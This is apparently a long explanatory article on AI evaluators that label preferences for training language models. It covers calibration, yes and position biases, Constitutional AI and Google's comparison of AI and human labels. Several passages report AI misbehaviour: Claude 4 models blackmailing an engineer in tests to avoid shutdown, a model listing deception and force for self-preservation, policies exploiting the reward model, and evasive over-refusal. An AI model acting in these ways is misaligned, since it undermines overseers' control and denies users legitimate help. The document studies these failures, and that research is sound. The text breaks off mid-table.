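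In the same experiments, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. This bias matters when a policy judges its own responses. Putting the response in the user's message reduces the overconfidence and takes no extra effort.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for the damage to calibration. If answers that a model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its prediction loss by giving them less probability. Pre-training should make such easy improvements, but RLHF and DPO do not minimize that loss. The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments, using sampled answers instead of yes/no tokens. Pre-trained models that answered directly were nearly all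 well calibrated, while post-trained ones were often overconfident. Among three models descended from Mistral 7B, the one with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, and the one with added DPO did not.

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward includes it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), training on right-or-wrong rewards substantially worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, and adding a reward for accurate confidence improved it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3.7 points on average, so going back to a pre-trained evaluator loses some accuracy.

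### When the evaluator reasons first

Reasoning before giving a verdict may make an evaluator more accurate, but it usually makes the probability of the final token less reliable. In tests of models that read images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in most settings. In one case, the expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so the longer they reasoned, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning did not raise accuracy.

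When a model writes out an argument before answering, its yes probability can be overconfident, probably because the argument settles the answer before the model reaches the answer token. The token's probability then reflects only the doubt that remains after that one argument. Anthropic found these overconfident labels in Constitutional AI and clamped them to a middle range.

Sampling several arguments and measuring how often their conclusions agree avoids the problem. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all sixteen comparisons in *The Cost of Reasoning*. But each judgment then takes several times as much compute.

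### Which biases cancel

Some errors in the yes probability don't affect how the evaluator compares two responses to the same question. Suppose the evaluator in the carpet example leans toward "Yes" and adds 2 to every margin. The yes probabilities rise from 0.82 and 0.55 to 0.97 and 0.90, so the evaluator looks far too lenient, but the margins still differ by 1.3.

| Bias in the evaluator | Margin of A | Margin of B | Soft label for A |
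|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Adds 2 to every response | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| Adds 0.5 per 100 words (A has 300, B has 40) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Adds 2 for a promise that the method is safe, which only B makes | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.33 |

The length bias exaggerates the preference for A. The bias toward reassuring language reverses it, so the label favors scrubbing with hot water. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to reward reassuring language.

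Even a uniform yes bias cancels exactly only if it adds the same constant to each margin. Suppose instead that the evaluator says "Yes" 40% of the time regardless of the text and judges normally otherwise. The yes probabilities become 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.89 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73. The ranking stays the same, but the label falls to 0.75.

Biases that depend on the text are common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias toward "no" that was strongest when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. A correct response that relies on an obscure fact could therefore get a lower yes probability than a mediocre one about something familiar.

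Newer judges still have these problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, each changing something that should not affect the verdict. The median 2026 language model judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

### Measured yes bias

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, which survey researchers call "acquiescence bias". To test a model for it, researchers ask the same question in opposite forms, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so it should say "yes" half the time.

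Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models yes/no questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean toward "no". That conclusion depends on the baseline for "no" answers, which was how often the models picked the second option in a neutral question such as "Valid or Void?" Pairing the counts from the "agree" and "disagree" wordings in the same English data instead shows four models leaning toward "yes" (Llama 3.1 8B at 63%, Mistral Small at 60%, Gemma 2 27B at 64% and Llama 3.3 70B at 65%) and GPT-4o almost even at 49%. Under both wordings, all five models chose the first option less often than in the neutral question. This could reflect reluctance to endorse a proposition or the order in which the neutral question listed the options.

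Other studies find leans in both directions, so it isn't safe to assume which way a new evaluator will lean. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which asked models about stories in several languages, every combination of model and language leaned toward "no" on plainly worded questions. The average lean was −0.11, which corresponds to saying "yes" 39% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

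The answer format can also hide a bias. Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. If a model answers inconsistently when a question is reversed so that "yes" endorses a different course of action, the cause could be a bias toward the word, toward its position in the prompt, or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by varying the order of the options and replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

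Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" to both forms of every question. Nearly all of it came from the word (−0.70) and the position (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on yes/no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. "Yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, so opposite biases toward the word and the verdict can offset each other and then reappear when the format changes.

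Examples in the prompt can also create a yes bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge graded answers to questions about videos after seeing a few graded examples. When a quarter or half of the examples said "Yes", its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. With one set that skewed toward "Yes", the rate on one dataset rose to 86%, 29.5 points above the consensus. A skew toward "No" caused no comparable error. Worked examples helped calibration in the 2022 experiments, but their verdicts evidently need to be balanced.

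### Remedies

An evaluator can answer both "Does the response satisfy the principle?" and "Does the response violate the principle?" Subtracting the second answer's margin (the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit) from the first's and halving the result removes a constant bias toward "Yes". If the true margin for a response is 1.5 and the bias is 2, the measured margins are 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and half their difference is 1.5.

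Asking the reversed question and subtracting its score works only if the evaluator treats the two questions as opposites. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether pre-trained models support exactly one of a statement and its negation in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. Models with up to 14 billion parameters did so better than chance in only 16% to 23% of cases. The test used sentence completions, and instruction-tuned evaluators may handle explicit questions better. Reversal also does not correct errors of judgment. If a promise of safety makes the evaluator more willing to say "satisfies" and less willing to say "violates", subtraction does not remove that bias.

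The wording of any single pair of questions can skew the answers, so Huang averaged over twelve pairs for each dilemma. Both the averaged yes/no answers and the models' free-text decisions, which a second model classified, agreed well with ratings on numerical scales. Free text avoids the fixed answer words but gives a decision without a probability.

**Subtracting a baseline.** *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* suggests addressing yes/no bias with a 2021 method by Zhao and colleagues, which measures the model's bias on an input with no content. In the carpet example, this would mean having the evaluator judge a blank response and subtracting that response's margin from those of A and B. The correction makes thresholds more meaningful but doesn't change a preference label, because the same number is subtracted from both margins.

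A formula fitted to a small set of human-labeled responses can correct the margin between the yes and no logits. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses regression this way to correct judges that recognize good outputs but accept too many bad ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, fit two numbers, a and b, and use logistic(a × margin + b) as the probability. The offset b corrects a constant lean toward yes or no, and it cancels when two responses are compared. The slope a corrects overconfidence, as a temperature does, and changes the soft labels.

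Their evaluator judges whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, and its probability serves as the reward, without a reward model. The probability comes from an extra output layer trained for making decisions. For comparison, the researchers took the ordinary token probabilities of the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model and applied the same averaging over option orders and two-parameter fit. During training, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the policy's own responses was 0.074 with the extra layer and 0.141 with token probabilities. The two-parameter fit evidently did not make ordinary token probabilities accurate on a new policy's responses.

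Training with the special layer's probabilities raised a small Qwen model from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard math test, nearly the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. But on problems the policy mostly failed, the evaluator's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the evaluator. Math answers are also easier to check than most principles.

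### The choice of answer word: TOPReward

An evaluator can use answers other than "Yes" and "No". *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) scores videos of robots by the log-probability that a model's next token is "True". The prompt shows the model the video so far, states that the robot completes a given task, and asks whether the statement is true. The method uses no reward model and no extra training.

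The researchers chose "True" by comparing successful and failed attempts. Among all tokens, it had the largest difference in average probability between the two groups at the end of the video. But the prompt asks whether the statement is "True or not", which leaves little probability for "Yes" in either group, so the result does not show that "True" is a better answer word than "Yes" in general. A fair comparison would require rewriting the question to suit each word and testing how well each word's probability ranks the attempts.

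The scores followed the robots' progress well. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the scores and their times in the video. This correlation should be near 1 for a successful attempt. On their own benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.942 with the probability of "True", but only 0.316 with an earlier method in which the model writes progress as a number. The score also depended on the task description, not just elapsed time. Pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction lowered the average log-probability from −1.68 to −5.04.

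The formatting around the question mattered about as much as the method. When the researchers wrapped the same prompt in the chat template that marks user and assistant turns, the average correlation across three robot types fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface imposes a chat format, did worse with token probabilities than with written numbers. Instruction-tuned models often open a reply with a word like "Sure", which may take probability away from the answer word.

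Chen and colleagues used margins, instead of the probability of "True" alone, to decide whether a whole attempt had succeeded. They subtracted the average True/False margin early in the video from the average near the end, which removes any bias from the scene and the instruction that is present before the robot has done much. They then combined the result with a Yes/No margin for the full video. With Qwen3-VL-32B, this score ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer, a reward model trained for the purpose.

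## Anthropic's Constitutional AI: labels from written principles, distilled into a preference model

Anthropic turned to AI labels partly because the paid online workers who compared its earlier assistant's responses had rewarded evasive replies, since these do no harm. That assistant, trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, often answered sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, it could get stuck giving such replies for the rest of the conversation.

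In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with an AI evaluator's judgments against written principles, and distilled those judgments into a reward model. They kept the human labels for helpfulness. The evaluator chose between two responses, so the experiment tests AI labels and distillation but not the yes/no format.

### Critique and revision

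A supervised stage comes before the reinforcement learning. It starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so the model tends to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave it red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful output. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended a made-up app. The researchers then told it to point out what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply to remove the harm. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

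In this stage, a principle is a pair of instructions, one to criticize a response and one to rewrite it. The researchers wrote 16 such pairs and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out barely changed the harmlessness scores for large models.

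The fine-tuned model writes the responses that the evaluator compares, and it is also the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore scores responses much like those it learned from, at least early in training.

### From a choice between (A) and (B) to a soft label

The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts. A separate language model, normally one with only pre-training, evaluates them. Its prompt begins with a few worked examples, followed in the same format by the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". One of the principles is to choose the response "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

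The researchers read off the probabilities of the two answers and scale them to sum to 1. If each answer is a single token, this is again a logistic function of a difference between logits:

label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = logistic( logit of (A) − logit of (B) )

With logits of 3.3 for (A) and 2.0 for (B), the label is logistic(1.3) = 0.79, the same as in the carpet example. That label was computed from the difference between two separate yes/no margins, one for each response. Here the evaluator compares the responses directly, so the 1.3 contains no information about how good either one is. Even if both responses explain how to build a bomb, the evaluator has to divide its probability between them. The choice format loses nothing that this reward model could have learned, because distillation would discard the absolute level anyway. But the evaluator's output could not serve as a moderation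 filter or as a direct score for a single response.

Subtracting one yes/no margin from another also cancels any constant lean toward "yes", whereas a lean toward "(A)" stays in the preference label. If the evaluator adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, the better response in the example gets a label of 0.91 in first position and 0.57 in second. Because both responses come from the same model in arbitrary order, this lean mostly adds noise, and the average label falls only from 0.79 to 0.74. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would remove the lean but require twice as many evaluations. Bai and colleagues made one comparison per prompt.

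### Drawing a principle at random

The labeling stage has its own 16 principles, which overlap heavily. Under several, the model simply picks the less harmful response, while others mention racism, illegal activity or suitability for children. Under one, it picks the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The researchers chose all 16 ad hoc and said a wider group should redevelop such principles for real use.

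The evaluator labels each pair using one principle drawn at random. This works because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so averaging the loss over random labels is the same as using the average label. If one principle gives a pair a label of 0.99 and another gives it 0.40, the reward model would learn a probability of about 0.70 over many draws. Averaging the log-odds would instead give 0.89. Random draws therefore limit the influence of a principle that produces a label very close to 0 or 1.

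The evaluator labels each pair using one randomly drawn principle, so the averaging happens across similar pairs in the dataset. Bai and colleagues judged qualitatively that the resulting reward model was notably more robust than one trained on labels that all used the same principle. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, suggest that averaging over all the principles for every pair might produce better labels. They did not test this, and with 16 principles it would take 16 evaluator passes per pair instead of one.

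### How well the evaluator chooses

Bai and colleagues tested the evaluator before using its labels. They used 438 pairs of responses, each written so that one response was better than the other. Of these, 221 came from an older set on which models already scored well over 90%. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder. Most of these new pairs concern subtle harms, and in some the better response is harmless and helpful while the worse one is evasive.

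Anthropic's researchers compared pre-trained language models, answering in the (A)/(B) format, with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The language models performed better as they got larger, and the larger ones improved significantly further when they reasoned in writing first. Averaging the probabilities from five separate arguments improved performance slightly. The largest models in the paper, at 52 billion parameters, approached the reward model's performance, and the researchers expected larger ones to match it.

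The test is somewhat unfair to the human-trained model. Anthropic's researchers chose the right answers and wanted to penalize evasion, but crowdworkers had rewarded evasion in the company's existing harmlessness data. A reward model that faithfully learned those preferences would score lower as a result.

Another test, in which the evaluator classified the assistant's behavior in each of 254 conversations as harmful or ethical with no second response for comparison, is closer to a yes/no judgment. Reasoning and worked examples also raised accuracy significantly on this test.

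### Soft, hard and clamped labels

When the evaluator answered without reasoning, soft labels led to much better policies than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect that calibration explains this. The evaluator's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the 438 pairs, consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' findings for multiple-choice questions. Bai and colleagues compared the labels by the quality and variety of the policies' responses, and did not report a measured difference.

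For labels with reasoning, Anthropic switched to a helpful RLHF model as the evaluator, because it wrote better arguments, and prompted it with "Let's think step-by-step". The model usually named the better response in its argument, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so Anthropic clamped the labels, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so Anthropic used the narrower range for its main results.

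The table shows the reward gap that would fit each label exactly. The last column shows how much the best policy would then shift the odds between the two responses, relative to the starting model, with an illustrative KL penalty strength of β = 0.1.

| Label for the preferred response | Reward gap | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 58 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | about 1 million |
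| 0.99 | 4.60 | about 10^20 |

A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it would not reproduce these gaps exactly. But labels near 1 still push it toward rewards that overwhelm the penalty.

Clamping does not restore the information that reasoning removed. Almost all the labels had been near 0 or 1, so clamping turned most of them into 0.4 or 0.6. These values show which response the evaluator chose but almost nothing about how strongly it preferred that response. They also imply a 40% chance that the choice is wrong, compared with 5% under the correction for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used with human labels. If the evaluator is right much more than 60% of the time, the clamped labels are underconfident. Clamping therefore probably helped by restraining the reward model rather than by making the labels accurate.

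Milder harmlessness labels may also have helped by keeping harmlessness from dominating the combined reward, since the reward model learned from human labels for helpfulness too. The published comparisons do not distinguish this explanation from the first.

### What the policy learned

The researchers trained the reward model on all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the AI evaluator and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by crowdworkers, so its single score covers both harmlessness and helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLHF. Training the policy then requires only prompts, and the researchers had a language model write almost a million more.

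New crowdworkers then compared the finished models. Each wrote the human side of a conversation and, at every turn, chose between responses from two models. Bai and colleagues used 10,274 of these choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness to calculate Elo scores for 24 versions of the models. The policies trained with AI harmlessness labels were significantly more harmless than the RLHF policies and the model from the supervised stage, and less harmful than the RLHF policies at the same level of helpfulness. Labels produced with reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than labels produced without it.

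The policies were also almost never evasive. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, an RLHF model replied only "I'm sorry. I won't respond". The policy trained on AI labels objected to the wording and discussed shelters, affordable housing and mental health treatment.

The policy began to exploit the reward model when it was trained too much. It responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added out-of-place reassurances. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly said no, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Sympathetic phrases probably scored well under principles used to select the more thoughtful or friendly response. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, and the policy's responses seemed to improve.

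### The comparison with human labels

The Elo scores overstate the advantage of AI labels over human ones, because the crowdworkers who labeled the baseline's data followed a different standard from the final raters. Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, but it told the final raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open response when both were similarly harmless. Several of the AI evaluator's principles already favored thoughtful or respectful answers, so training on its labels encouraged roughly what the raters would prefer, while the older human labels partly encouraged responses they would mark down.

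The baseline's scores fit this account. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. The RLHF model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness also differed much less in harmlessness than in Anthropic's earlier work, which the researchers attribute to the new instructions.

Other conditions differed too. Most of the workers who supplied the old labels came through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while the final raters came from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. The policies trained with AI labels started from the model already trained on revised responses, and the RLHF policies started from a pre-trained model.

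The policy trained on human labels looks less harmful on a measure that does not penalize evasion. In separate red-teaming exercises, people had rated how well they succeeded in provoking harm, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers trained a language model to predict those ratings. On 64 red-teaming prompts, with 256 responses to each, the predicted harm fell steadily during training for both the policies with AI labels and the policy with human labels. The latter had evidently learned harmlessness, but also a habit of refusing that Anthropic no longer wanted.

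A fair test would have had people relabel the same pairs under the new instructions. The experiment still shows a practical advantage of AI labels, because changing the standard required only new principles and another run of the evaluator. At Lambert's 2026 prices, relabeling all 182,831 pairs would cost less than $2,000 with AI labels and about $183,000 or more with human labels.

### Specific and general principles

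The 2022 principles mostly concern familiar harms such as toxicity, prejudice and crime. Kundu and colleagues turned to subtler problems in what models say about themselves. When they asked a model trained only for helpfulness what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. They studied only such statements and did not assume that a model has desires.

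The researchers wrote four principles for each of five model traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a tendency to seek risk. A pre-trained evaluator with 175 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses in the (A)/(B) format, and the researchers trained a reward model on the soft labels. In a second version, they kept the questions, responses and evaluator but replaced the principles with nine wordings of a single idea, the good of humanity. With one wording, the evaluator has to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

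Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, by checking whether a harmless answer scored higher than a risky one. The models trained on specific principles did slightly better on average. Those trained on general principles came close for some traits, but on the desire for an identity they scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues note that the connection between that trait and the good of humanity is not obvious.

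The size of the reward model mattered more than the difference between the two sets of principles. The researchers trained reward models with 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters on the same labels, and the general principles seemed to work only at 175 billion. The specific principles also worked much better at that size than at 52 billion. The evaluator was equally large throughout, so the smaller reward models failed to learn distinctions that the labels contained. A small reward model may therefore miss the subtle judgments that require a large evaluator.

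Response pairs from a 6.4-billion-parameter model, however, produced better reward models than pairs from models with 22 billion or 175 billion parameters, possibly because the smaller model's responses varied more.

Kundu and colleagues also tested reward models on 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the more harmless one. The largest model trained on general principles picked the more harmless response more often than an equally large model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though crowdworkers had set the answers. This is a striking result for AI labels, but the human-trained model had a harder task because it had also learned to reward helpfulness, and the more helpful of two replies to a bad request is often the more harmful.

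The researchers next trained three policies, each from the same partly trained helpful model and without the critique-and-revision stage.

| Labels for the reward model | Form of the AI labels | Crowdworkers' verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 97,706 AI labels from the general principles | Soft | Grew less helpful with training |
| The same AI labels and 97,706 human labels for helpfulness | Hard | As helpful as the policy with the 2022 principles and nearly as harmless |
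| 97,706 AI labels from the 2022 principles and 97,706 human labels for helpfulness | Clamped to 40–60% | The standard of comparison |

The first policy is the only one whose reward model used no human labels. It peaked after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning and then became evasive. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of helpfulness data, and the policy that had such data did not have this problem. None of the nine principles asked the evaluator to reward helpfulness, so the experiment does not show that the helpfulness labels had to come from people.

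The second policy did well with hard labels, which the researchers chose to match the binary human labels. This makes the advantage of soft labels found in 2022 seem less general, though the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

As in the 2022 comparison, the ranking of the three policies depended on whether the measure counted a refusal as a success. The policy without helpfulness labels appeared safest by predicted harm, but crowdworkers, who were instructed to penalize evasion, eventually rated it less harmless than the other two.

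Yes/no answers from both policies trained on the general principles could also mislead. When asked whether they would say various statements about politics, religion and personality, the policies answered "No" to almost everything, including opposite opinions. In their full responses, they wrote that an AI system should not take a position, so "No" alone could mean either disagreement or no stated view.

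A broad principle leaves the evaluator to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this "a potentially huge problem", since the interpretation depends on the pre-training data and will vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, adds that developers may find it hard to detect any resulting bias before deployment. OpenAI researchers have also objected that general principles leave too much to the evaluator's discretion. Specific principles give finer control over the harms they name, but someone has to think of those harms in advance.

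### How Anthropic uses a constitution now

Anthropic's constitution has grown from short instructions for an evaluator into a long description of the character the company wants its models to have. *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so all other guidance and training should agree with it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the document is used in training. They started with a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

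Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations. Misbehavior in three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They had selected the examples with a language model, and selecting them by the RLHF reward model's score worked even worse. They believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in such a setting.

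Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice achieved the same result with 1/28 as much text. In the final step of producing that advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote its response to fit. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%. The procedure closely resembles the critique-and-revision stage of 2022, but uses a passage of reasoning instead of a one-sentence principle.

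Anthropic also teaches the constitution through text that resembles pre-training data. Training models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% of trials to 19%. Gains like this survived later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models and covered a limited set of temptations. These methods don't replace the reward, and Kutasov and colleagues list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the unsolved problems. The evaluator's labels were meant to ensure this consistency in 2022.

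Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. In the May experiments, training on scenarios close to the tests improved results on the tests but not on separate audits, while training on the advice conversations improved both. Still, success on a few unfamiliar tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

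Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Bai and colleagues had hoped that step-by-step arguments would make an evaluator's decisions easier to inspect. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, an evaluator's argument for choosing (A) over (B) may omit much of what determined the choice.

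## Google's direct comparison of AI and human labels

Constitutional AI changed the labelers, their instructions and the starting model together, so it could not isolate the effect of replacing human labelers with a model. Lee and colleagues at Google isolated that effect much better. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, had a language model compare the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a policy against each reward model and asked people which policy's responses were better. They first released the work in 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

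### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

The experiments cover three tasks. For summarization, Google used OpenAI's dataset of 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For the two dialogue tasks, it used separate Anthropic datasets, each with more than 40,000 training pairs. People had picked the more helpful and honest reply in one dataset and the less harmful reply in the other.

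The main evaluator was PaLM 2 L, the largest model in the experiments, which Google had instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Its summarization prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gives the post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The evaluator writes an explanation of which summary is better. The researchers append this explanation and "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, then read the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. A softmax over these two log-probabilities gives the soft label. As with Anthropic's (A)/(B) format, the label doesn't show whether either summary is good.

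The dialogue prompts are shorter. The harmlessness prompt includes two worked examples and no reasoning step. The evaluator picks the *more* harmful reply, so its probabilities have to be swapped before training.

### Position bias and averaging over both orders

Lee and colleagues ran every pair through the evaluator twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two probabilities. In the earlier example of an evaluator that leans toward the first response, the averaged label is 0.74, a little below the unbiased 0.79.

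Averaging probabilities across both orders helps more when the evaluator reasons first, because its labels tend to be close to 0 or 1. If it gives response A a probability of 0.98 when A is listed first and 0.04 when A is listed second, the average is 0.51. Averaging therefore turns a verdict that depends on the order into a near tie and preserves the strength of a consistent one, whereas Anthropic's clamping to 40–60% weakened both.

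The researchers also counted how often evaluators of three sizes chose the same position in both orders on the summarization task.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Position bias may explain most of the smallest model's poor agreement. Suppose the averaged label is right half the time on pairs where the evaluator's answer changes with the order of the responses. The labels on the remaining pairs would then have to be right about 84% of the time for PaLM 2 L, 80% for S and 79% for XS to produce the overall rates in the table. The XS model would then be nearly as accurate as the S model on pairs where order doesn't change its answer, but order changes its answer on more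 than half the pairs. A yes/no evaluator that sees one response at a time cannot have position bias.

Newer evaluators still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) ran almost the same test on summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same position in both orders ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt, and moving the article from the top to the bottom reversed the position preference of three of the four judges. PaLM 2 L fits this pattern, since Google's prompt put the post first, but the two smaller PaLM models do not. Small models also did badly in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), where reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts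 in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A judge's position bias on one task does not predict its bias on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on chatbot replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight net lean, choosing one position about 54% of the time. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), where each pair was shown in both orders, the same model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one.

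Averaging makes most sense if the contradictory verdicts fall on pairs that are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which ranks texts that people had already scored, found that they mostly do. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with contradictory verdicts were barely more alike in wording or content than other pairs, but similar texts can still differ in quality. They also found that letting judges answer "equal" and adding a reflection step together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

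### How far the evaluator agrees with people

To measure agreement, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a choice and compared it with the human label on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
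| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The evaluator matched the human label on 78.0% of summary comparisons, while OpenAI estimated that people agreed with one another on 73–77%. This comparison favors the evaluator, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summary pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, whereas OpenAI's estimate covers the whole dataset.

Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instruction lowered agreement to 69.8%. The choice of example does not explain this, because none of ten randomly chosen examples beat the basic prompt without any. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement, to 76.2% at a low sampling temperature and 72.8% at a high one. Anthropic had seen a slight gain from averaging over five explanations. Lee and colleagues suspect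 that random sampling produced worse explanations than always taking the most probable token.

A small gain in agreement with human labels can matter after training. The researchers trained one summarization policy with labels from the basic prompt and another with labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning, which agreed with human labels 1.9 percentage points more often. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. Yet the second policy's reward model matched 74.2% of held-out human labels, while the first's matched 77.9%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A Skywork reward model scored higher on the RewardBench 2 test than the evaluators the project considered, but policies trained on its scores were significantly worse in early experiments, so the project labeled its data with Qwen3 235B instead. Accuracy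 on human labels is evidently a poor predictor of which labels will train the better policy.

It also no longer separates strong evaluators from weaker ones. Norman and colleagues compared their judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
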